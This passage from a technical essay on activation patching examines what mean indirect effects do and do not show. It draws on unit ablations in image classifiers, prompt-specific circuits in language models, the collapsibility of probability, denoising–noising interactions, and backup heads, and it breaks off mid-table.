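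A researcher can check Fisher's null for the images in a dataset without a statistical test, because a single image with an effect larger than rounding error refutes it. The result is the same for probability, log-probability and margin, since each is a strictly increasing function of the others. If patching leaves one of them unchanged on an image, it leaves the other two unchanged as well. The result for Neyman's null can depend on the measure. Layer A's mean effect, for example, was close to zero in probability but well above zero in margin.

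The effect on one image can itself be an average. A photograph has only one greyscale copy under a fixed conversion, but random noise gives a different corrupted image with every draw. If a patch helps under some draws and harms under others, its effects can cancel in the average for that image, even before averaging over the dataset. Similarly, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced a layer's output in a language model with its output on other prompts. They used 15 replacements for each prompt because the effect varied substantially from one to the next.

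## Does this happen in real models?

Averages do hide large effects in real models. Removing one unit from an image classifier can lower accuracy on a single class by 23 percentage points while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. It is less clear how often this happens in activation patching. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where some studies find that a model uses different components for different prompts and others find that it mostly reuses the same ones.

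### Removing units from image classifiers

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene. They then removed one unit (a filter) at a time by setting its weights to zero, and measured how far accuracy fell on new photographs, overall and for each class.

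One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. With 200 test photographs per class, those two drops amount to about 76 fewer correct answers, roughly half of the net loss over all 73,000 photographs. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

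For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points but lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, whereas removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will always do badly by chance. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions in the layer's activations, each a mixture of many units, and the worst-hit class then lost less. Chance affects both results in the same way, so it can't explain the difference.

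Overall and per-class accuracy also led to opposite conclusions about which units matter. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units, which respond much more strongly to one class than to the rest, were no more important to overall accuracy than other units, and argued that studying them might therefore be misleading. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding in AlexNet, where removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but they also found that it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more.

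Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first hidden layer has only 20 units, and removing one of them often lowered the overall accuracy of 94.6% sharply:

- Removing unit 12 cost 44.5 points overall. The digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points, while four other digits lost less than 10.
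- Removing unit 19 cost 11.6 points overall, mostly because the network stopped recognising the digit 1.
- Removing unit 3 cost 25.4 points overall but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

The number of classes explains part of the contrast with AlexNet. If a network stops recognising one class, overall accuracy can fall by about 10 points when there are ten equally common classes, but by no more than 0.27 points when there are 365. Likewise, a layer that matters for only one class can visibly shift the mean indirect effect on CIFAR-10 but will hardly change it on ImageNet.

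These two studies are several years old, and neither used activation patching. They set units to zero, which resembles noising, but the zero doesn't come from a run on another image, so later layers may receive combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. Both also measured accuracy rather than probability, so they missed any effect too small to change a prediction.

A class's accuracy is also an average over images. The model classified about 46 fewer of the 200 youth hostel photographs correctly, and the bed unit may have mattered only in those where a bed was visible.

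Training also affects how concentrated the effects are. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step. The damage to the worst-hit class became much smaller for every unit in that layer, so their figures for the original AlexNet may not hold for other classifiers.

### One task, several circuits

Researchers who study language models usually look for one circuit per task. They score each connection between components on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Patching every connection separately would take too many runs, so researchers often estimate the scores with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the average gradient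 of the output metric at several points between the two inputs.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what this averaging does to a dataset that mixes addition with entity binding, where the task is to name what is in one box after reading which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections for each circuit. They scored faithfulness by logit difference, on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than corrupting every component.

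| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture works on both, largely by combining the two separate circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores might wrongly conclude that the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

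Rai and colleagues then looked for such differences within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They counted a circuit as transferring to another variant if it did as well there as that variant's own circuit, within the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table counts pairs of variants across three models, so the same pair can be counted up to three times.

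| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John-and-Mary sentences | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions for fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 101 of those pairs come from entity binding, so this fraction mostly reflects that one task. Circuits transferred both ways for every pair of repeated sequences, but for only three of the 21 pairs of John-and-Mary sentences.

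Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs with no transfer the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not vice versa. The drop in faithfulness can still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in an entity-binding prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

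Even circuits that failed to transfer shared many connections. Rai and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. If the circuits in a pair are the same size, these values mean that they share about 62% and 70% of their connections. The model seems to handle such variants with partly different circuits rather than two separate ones.

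Rai and colleagues also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered for each one. For the seven pairs with no transfer, the clusters separated the two variants almost completely. But when they found a circuit for each cluster, the circuits showed a clear division between the variants in only four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, clusters didn't consistently do better than random groups. This kind of clustering can reveal stark differences between prompts but may miss subtler ones.

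Wu and colleagues found a sharper division when they selected a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in their singular-or-plural task. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

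An effect can even change sign between prompts. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one sentence and patched it on another, where it made the model favour singular verbs. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in countless ways.

It may also be hard to guess which prompts belong together. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each of many John-and-Mary sentences. The method works backwards from the attention heads that directly affect the answer, looking for the earlier outputs that made each head attend where it did. It doesn't use patching. The sentences combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names, so the right answer came either first or second in the opening pair.

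In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one cluster for each order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on the wording. Because the same sentences cluster differently in the two models, a researcher can't tell from the sentences alone which ones are safe to average.

### Evidence for shared mechanisms

Scores that vary widely from prompt to prompt don't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores in their data to division by a total effect close to zero. They also found that a single prompt's score can jump as the circuit grows. On one sentence, unfaithfulness (where 0 is perfect) was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. A poor score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is missing something important.

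Wu and colleagues found that circuits for single prompts from the same template were highly similar in most cases, but that circuits differed between templates. Averaging within a template probably loses little, even if the scores vary a lot, but averaging over templates can combine circuits that have almost nothing in common.

Their explanation of extreme scores applies only to ratios. An indirect effect measured as a difference in probability has no denominator, so a small total effect can't inflate it. If such effects vary between images, the cause must be either the model or the way softmax converts margins to probabilities.

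*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for shared components. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated directly into words, names the task. For both of these prompts, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words such as "cities". On average over 17 tasks, the two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads.

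This percentage covers only heads whose output can be read in this way, and only prompts that the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier work found a different kind of task representation, which mostly relies on different heads for the two styles. A model can therefore use some components for both styles and others for only one.

Yang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the shared heads have the same function in both prompt styles. They recorded the heads' average activations on prompts of one style, scaled them up, and patched them into bare prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had answered wrongly. Activations from the two styles improved accuracy by similar amounts, but activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending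 on the task.

The heads' outputs varied in strength from prompt to prompt. When the model answered wrongly, fewer of the heads were active and their outputs were weaker. Replacing these outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts corrected some of the errors. In a case like this, an average over prompts can identify the right heads but hide how much their influence varies.

Misleading prompts could also activate heads for another task. One prompt was meant to ask for a product's maker, but one of its examples paired a missile with North Korea, which could be either its maker or its country. Prompts containing this example activated the "maker" heads less strongly and the "country" heads more strongly than unambiguous prompts did. A photograph with cues for two classes might cause similar competition in an image classifier, though this experiment doesn't test that.

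In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report a similar mixture of shared and separate parts. They traced which features inside a language model allow a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to detect concepts such as toxicity. The resulting graphs had a common core across prompts, but their outer parts differed.

### Whole components and single neurons

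These studies may disagree partly because they examine parts of different sizes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared large and small parts directly, using five language models and six tasks with 1,000 examples each. They estimated the importance of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and of single MLP neurons, using both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

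For each example, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts as its circuit. The task's circuit consisted of every part that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They defined reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To test whether a task's circuit was specific to that task, they set the circuit's activations to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

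| | Whole components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing a task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from removing a task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across a task's examples, but also across tasks, so removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but removing those that do usually harms the task far more than removing another task's neurons does. The exception was the task with John-and-Mary sentences, where removing the neurons had no effect on accuracy.

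Reuse of components is high partly because there are so few of them. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components (eight attention heads and one MLP block in each of 26 layers), so the top 10% contains 23. Under EAP-IG, the task circuits of the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks (93.5% and 98.5%). Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 have at least 20 in common, so examples that rely mainly on MLP blocks will show high reuse whatever those blocks are doing.

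A layer can have the same effect on two images even when the effects of its individual neurons differ between them. In a simplified example, one neuron in an MLP responds to feathers and another to wheels, and a researcher patches each neuron separately and then the whole MLP.

| Patched part | Effect on a photograph of a bird | Effect on a photograph of a car | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
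| Feather neuron | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wheel neuron | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The mean for the whole MLP is correct for both photographs, but it doesn't show that the MLP recovers different information on each. The means for the neurons are wrong for both photographs.

Franco and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. Head 9.9 helps to produce the right name in the John-and-Mary sentences whichever name comes first, but it receives different signals in the two cases. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, head 9.9 used more general cues about the sentence's structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them. Patching the head's whole output would probably give a large effect for both orders, without showing that the signals differed.

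Connections are also finer units than components. GPT-2 small has 156 components (attention heads and MLP blocks) but on the order of 10,000 connections between them. Two prompts can use the same components with different connections, so Wu and colleagues could find almost no overlap in connections even if the prompts shared many components.

The results depend on how researchers measure importance and agreement, as well as on the size of the parts. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Average reuse under EAP-IG also falls to 38.5% if a component has to appear in every example's circuit rather than in half of them.

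Reuse also doesn't measure how large an effect is. A component can rank in the top 10% for every example and still have a much larger effect on some than on others. Li and Subramani's results for whole components therefore suggest that an average will often identify the important components, but not that it will be close to the effect on a typical example.

### From prompts to photographs

If vision models follow the same pattern, the layers that matter should vary less between photographs than the filters or neurons that matter. Two of the patching studies on images fit this, although they used different models and asked different questions. Rathi and Yu's top filter varied widely between photographs. In Wang and Lu's 12-layer transformer, the depth at which the patch stopped working varied by only about two layers for the middle half of the images. But in the greyscale study, the curves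 for the deer and the automobile differed from the average, even though the study patched three layers at a time for every token, which should also have made the results similar across images.

The language models in these studies are transformers, like the vision transformer in the greyscale study, but they predict the next word from a large vocabulary rather than classify images into a fixed list of classes. AlexNet is an image classifier, but its design is older and quite different. Results from these models therefore can't provide figures for a vision transformer, such as the share of photographs for which the layer with the highest mean effect is also the most important one.

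Most overlap figures for language-model circuits also rely on estimates of patching effects. The low agreement between EAP-IG and RelP suggests that some apparent differences between prompts could be errors in these estimates. An image study that compares a dozen layers can avoid this problem by patching each layer. For 12 layers and 1,000 photographs, this takes 12,000 patched runs plus 2,000 clean and corrupted runs.

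If every prompt follows one of a few templates, it isn't surprising that the circuits form distinct clusters. Photographs differ in pose, lighting, background and many other ways, so the effects of a patch may vary gradually from one photograph to the next. An average would then be misleading for images at either end of the range, even though the images didn't fall into separate groups.

Where groups do exist, they may not match the dataset's labels. Zhou and colleagues found large differences between classes, so class is an obvious way to divide photographs. But the model's use of colour may differ more between two photographs of deer than between a photograph of a deer and one of a horse.

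## What does a mean indirect effect establish?

If the mean indirect effect is 0.14, one patch raised the probability of the correct class by an average of 14 percentage points on one set of images. The patched layer may contribute a different amount when the network runs normally, because the effect of restoring a layer also depends on the state of the other layers.

### The quantity itself

Five choices determine a mean indirect effect:

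- the metric, such as the probability of the correct class
- the images, and how much weight each one gets
- the corruption, such as removing the colour
- the direction of patching, which is denoising or noising
- the activations that the researcher replaces, such as the attention outputs of layers 3 to 5 for every token

Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. For example, a layer's mean effect on blurred photographs is a different quantity from its mean effect on greyscale ones. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment, and the same is true of photographs. If the photographs are a random sample from a larger collection, the mean effect on them also estimates the mean effect on the whole collection, with some sampling error.

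A mean effect over several datasets depends on how they are weighted. *Causality ≠ Invariance* averages the effects within each dataset, then averages those means, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 0.30 on a dataset of 100 prompts and 0.10 on another of 900. Averaging the two means gives 0.20, while averaging over all 1,000 prompts gives 0.12.

### Why probabilities average well

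The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means:

(1/N) Σ_i [p_patched(i) − p_corrupted(i)] = mean p_patched − mean p_corrupted

This is true of any metric, but when the metric is probability, the two means on the right can also be read as expected accuracies. Suppose a classifier drew each label at random from its softmax probabilities instead of choosing the most probable class. It would label image i correctly with probability p(i), so its expected accuracy would be the mean of p over the images. The mean indirect effect is the change in this expected accuracy. If the mean effect were 0.14, the classifier would correctly label 140 more images per 1,000, on average.

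Real classifiers choose the most probable class rather than sampling one, so their accuracy can change by a different amount from the mean indirect effect. In a two-class model, raising the probability of the correct class from 0.10 to 0.45 adds 0.35 to the expected accuracy under sampling on that image but leaves the classifier's prediction wrong. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.10 but corrects the prediction.

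Epidemiologists call a measure of effect collapsible if its value for a whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019), in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, prove that a difference in risk is always collapsible, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the population. They also give an invented drug trial in which the odds ratio is not collapsible. The odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome with the drug by the odds without it, where an outcome with probability p has odds p/(1−p).

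| | Share of patients | Risk on placebo | Risk on the drug | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Women | 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 2.83 |

The drug triples the odds for men and for women separately, but not for men and women together. No weighted average of the two odds ratios equals the combined one, because every weighted average of 3 and 3 is 3. Pearce (2026) notes in *Collapsibility in case-control studies* that odds ratios are well established to behave this way even without confounding, that is, even when the groups being compared don't differ in some other relevant way.

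For an image classifier, collapsibility means that the mean indirect effect is the average of the class means, weighted by the number of photographs in each class. If a researcher reports the class means, readers can recompute the overall mean for a different mix of classes.

The margin is the logarithm of the odds, so it has the same problem as the odds ratio. Suppose two images have margins of −4 and 4 in the corrupted run, and a patch adds 2 to each. Their mean probability rises from 0.500 to 0.558. The log-odds of the mean probability rise from 0 to 0.23, far less than the 2 that the patch added to each margin.

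Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, attribute the discrepancy to the curved relationship between probabilities with and without treatment. If a treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, a probability of x becomes 10x/(1+9x). Applying this function to the average probability gives a different answer from applying it to each person's probability and then averaging. In their example, people's log-odds without treatment are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The treatment multiplies each person's odds by 10, but the odds calculated from the average probabilities rise by a factor of only about 1.6.

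The equivalent in patching is a patch that adds 2.3 to the margin of every image. It raises the mean probability from 0.50 to about 0.62, so the mean indirect effect is only 0.12. Daniel and colleagues explain that the gap shrinks when the starting values are closer together. Some gap is unavoidable, because any function that maps margins to probabilities between 0 and 1 must be nonlinear.

Collapsibility is a good reason to use probability to describe how a patch changes a model's average performance, but it is irrelevant to how the model works internally. The mean change in margin is still a correct average of the changes on individual images, and in this example it describes the patch better than 0.12 does.

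### Does a large effect mean that the layer does the work?

A layer's denoising and noising effects are equal only if its influence is the same whether the rest of the network is corrupted or clean. The difference between them is the interaction term of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. In probabilities it is

interaction = p_clean − p_denoised − p_noised + p_corrupted

where p_denoised and p_noised are the probabilities in the two patched runs. For the grey deer, this gives the same −0.25 as before.

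They prove that the interaction depends on curvature. Call everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream without passing through the patched component its bypass. The interaction is then

δ_M^T H̄ δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean run, δ_B is the same change for the bypass, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output metric with respect to the residual stream. To see how this works, suppose the stream is a single number z that starts at 0, the component adds 1, the bypass adds 2, and the output is z². The component raises the output by 1 when the bypass is corrupted (from 0 to 1) and by 5 when it is clean (from 4 to 9). The interaction is 4, which equals 1 × 2 × 2, since the second derivative of z² is 2.

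The interaction is zero if the corruption doesn't change the component, if it doesn't change the bypass, or if their effects on the output add. Its upper limit is lower when the clean and corrupted activations are closer together, as they are under a mild corruption. Measuring by logit difference removes only the part of the interaction that comes from softmax, because the curvature of every later layer also contributes.

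How much this matters varies widely between experiments. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by their mean denoising effects and by their mean noising effects, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.996 when the model had to choose a singular or plural verb, but 0.509 on the John-and-Mary sentences when the corruption replaced all the names. In GPT-2 medium, they report a correlation of only 0.15.

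The table gives some of their results for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, measured by logit difference and averaged over 1,000 pairs of John-and-Mary sentences.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
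| 8.6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Helps to detect which name is repeated | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 alone (denoising) recovers much of the right answer, but corrupting it alone (noising) does little damage. Head 8.6 is the most important head by noising and appears useless by denoising. This is probably because the corrupted sentence doesn't contain the right name, so a signal about where to look for it can't help. A researcher who used only denoising would miss head 8.6, and one who used only noising would underrate head 9.9, which copies the answer.

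Agreement between the two directions doesn't guarantee a complete result either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the sentences by swapping names instead of replacing all the names, the interactions nearly vanished and the two rankings almost matched. But noising ranked all four heads of the same type as 5.5 below the top 26, although they belong to the known circuit.

The interaction also suggests that a result may depend on the prompt, because the state of the rest of the model differs between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the magnitude of its mean. Head 10.6, for instance, had a mean effect of 0.31 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.65 over 1,000 prompts. If the effects were normally distributed, restoring the head would make the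 answer worse on about a third of the prompts.

The effect of a whole group of components can change sign in the same way. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was corrupted, so their contribution has no single value.

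Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report and study the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. Accounting for every interaction would mean testing every combination of clean and corrupted components. A 12-layer classifier has 4,096 such combinations of layers, few enough to test on a small model, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10^43.

A mean effect also doesn't establish which path the effect takes through the model. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that give the same results in ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to patch the connections between components separately, which is called path patching.

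### Interactions from softmax alone

Softmax creates an interaction between independent components, which can be positive or negative. Suppose each of two components adds 2 to the margin regardless of the other, and restoring both reproduces the clean run.

| Margin in the corrupted run | Effect of restoring one | Effect of restoring both | Sum of the separate effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
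| −3 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 | −0.24 |

The components' effects on the margin add, so the components neither depend on each other nor are redundant. Measured by probability, however, they seem to depend on each other on the first image and to be redundant on the second. The interaction in probability changes sign because the second derivative of the probability with respect to the margin, p(1−p)(1−2p), is positive below a probability of 0.5 and negative above it.

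On the first image, corrupting one component in the clean run (noising) lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.46, while the denoising effect is 0.22. On the second image, the noising effect is 0.22 and the denoising effect is 0.46. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of image, the mean effect is 0.34 for both noising and denoising, and the mean interaction is zero. A researcher who compared only the means would conclude that the two effects are equal, although they differ by more than a factor of two on every image.

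Recomputing the interaction in margins removes the part that comes from softmax. In the example above, the interaction becomes zero. For the grey deer, it is still −0.78, so the layer does matter less when the rest of the colour information is in place.

### Patching several layers together

If layers interact, the effect of patching a window of several layers can't be divided among them. Zhang and Nanda measured how much difference this makes for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers together, then restored the same layers one at a time and added up the effects. Using noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, they found that the highest joint effect exceeded the highest sum in every case:

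| Layers in the window | Joint effect divided by the sum of single-layer effects, at their peaks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, so part of the sharp peak in Meng and colleagues' study of factual recall came from patching layers together. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that the layers may jointly carry out a step that none of them completes alone.

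Softmax could also contribute, since it makes joint effects exceed the sum when the starting probability is low. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak across different window sizes, corruptions and metrics, including logit difference.

The effect of replacing two components together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced early MLP outputs in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must name a year later than a given one. Replacing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and replacing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. For MLP 0 and MLP 2, the joint drop was 0.391 less than the sum. MLP 2 seems to overlap in function with MLP 1 and to rely on MLP 0 for its input.

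In the greyscale study, the separate effects of layers 3, 4 and 5 might add up to much less than their joint effect at the peak, but we can't tell without numbers for single layers. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects seem small.

### Backup components

A component can have a small noising effect because another one compensates for its loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right answer with the damage from removing it. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. Compensation is usually incomplete, so removing the component still has a visible effect, though one much smaller than its contribution. According to Heimersheim and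 Nanda, the study that named the Hydra effect found that backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

The damage can stay hidden even when a researcher removes several components at once. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small. The model's lead for the right name changed by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

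They also prove that no score computed for single components in the intact model can always find backups, because a backup that is completely inactive until another component fails looks the same as a component that never matters. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head with the main heads in place and again without them, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing and not just on the amount of damage.

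Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons accounted for over half of the total effect. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for one answer to the value for the other, rather than removing the neurons. If backups switched on, their contribution should have stayed flat and then jumped. In 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, and in 52 of those 68 it moved against the main neurons. One neuron in Gemma 2 opposed the right answer in the normal model and came to support it as the main signal weakened and reversed.

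On this account, the later components always oppose the main signal, and removing that signal only takes away what they were opposing. The evidence covers components that Ahmad and colleagues chose because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components of the models. The two accounts may also be compatible. A component whose contribution is linear can happen to contribute nothing in the intact model, and a method that compares only the intact and damaged states would then make it look inactive.

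Some heads that researchers have labelled backups do not behave like backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight in GPT-2 small (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had about the same noising effect whether or not the main heads were working. By contrast, the effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they corrupted the main heads. They used activations from another sentence, whereas Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero. This difference may explain why the eight heads look more uniform in Gong and colleagues' study.

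Backups have the opposite effect on denoising. Two layers that can each supply the same colour information may both get a large mean effect, even though the clean network needs only one of them.

All of this evidence comes from language models. Vision transformers also have a residual stream, so their later layers could compensate in the same way, but these experiments don't measure how often they do.

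### Runs unlike anything in training

A corruption can remove the intended information and also disturb how the rest of the model works. Zhang and Nanda checked for this disturbance in the heads that copy the right name. On ordinary John-and-Mary sentences, these heads gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. With random noise, the heads gave the two names nearly equal attention, 0.26 and 0.21.

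The disturbance also limited what a patch could repair. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the copying heads, they recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only 0.49 after noise. With the same model and patch, the heads would look half as important under noise. They call this evidence tentative and recommend swaps wherever a suitable one exists, because the model then processes an ordinary sentence in both runs.

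Patching results depend on which part of the input a researcher corrupts, as well as how. Zhang and Nanda found all three main copying heads with almost every technique when they changed the first two names in the sentence, but missed most of them when they corrupted only the repeated name.

Converting a photograph to greyscale is a milder change than adding random noise, but a classifier trained mostly on colour photographs may still process the result in unusual ways. If so, part of a layer's indirect effect could come from repairing that disruption rather than from restoring colour itself. Comparing several corruptions, such as greyscale and a change of hue, could help separate these explanations.

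Patching itself can also create unusual activations, because it combines parts of two runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this is common across many methods. It distinguishes harmless cases, where later layers respond normally, from pernicious ones, where the unusual activation triggers behaviour that the network doesn't otherwise show.

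In a pernicious case, Makelov and colleagues switched on a normally inactive pathway by patching a single direction. For example, suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 in both runs. Restoring the whole activation changes (0, 0) to (2, 0), which doesn't affect the output. Restoring only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase equally, changes (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output then changes because the second number is 1, a value it had in neither run.

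Patching a whole layer's output avoids this problem, though it can still produce an unusual mixture later in the model. Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. To study this, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes a real model and adds pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. This creates known cases in which a patch works for the wrong reason, which can be used to score methods for detecting them.

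### Which claims does a mean support?

Suppose a researcher restores one layer's attention outputs in the greyscale runs of 1,000 photographs and finds a mean indirect effect of 0.14, measured by probability. The table lists what she could and couldn't conclude from this number alone.

| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patch raised the average probability of the correct class by 0.14 on these photographs | Yes | This is the definition of the mean |
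| If the model drew labels at random from its softmax, it would get 140 more right on average | Yes | Expected accuracy is the mean probability of the correct class |
| The patch helped on at least 140 photographs | Yes | No single effect can exceed 1 |
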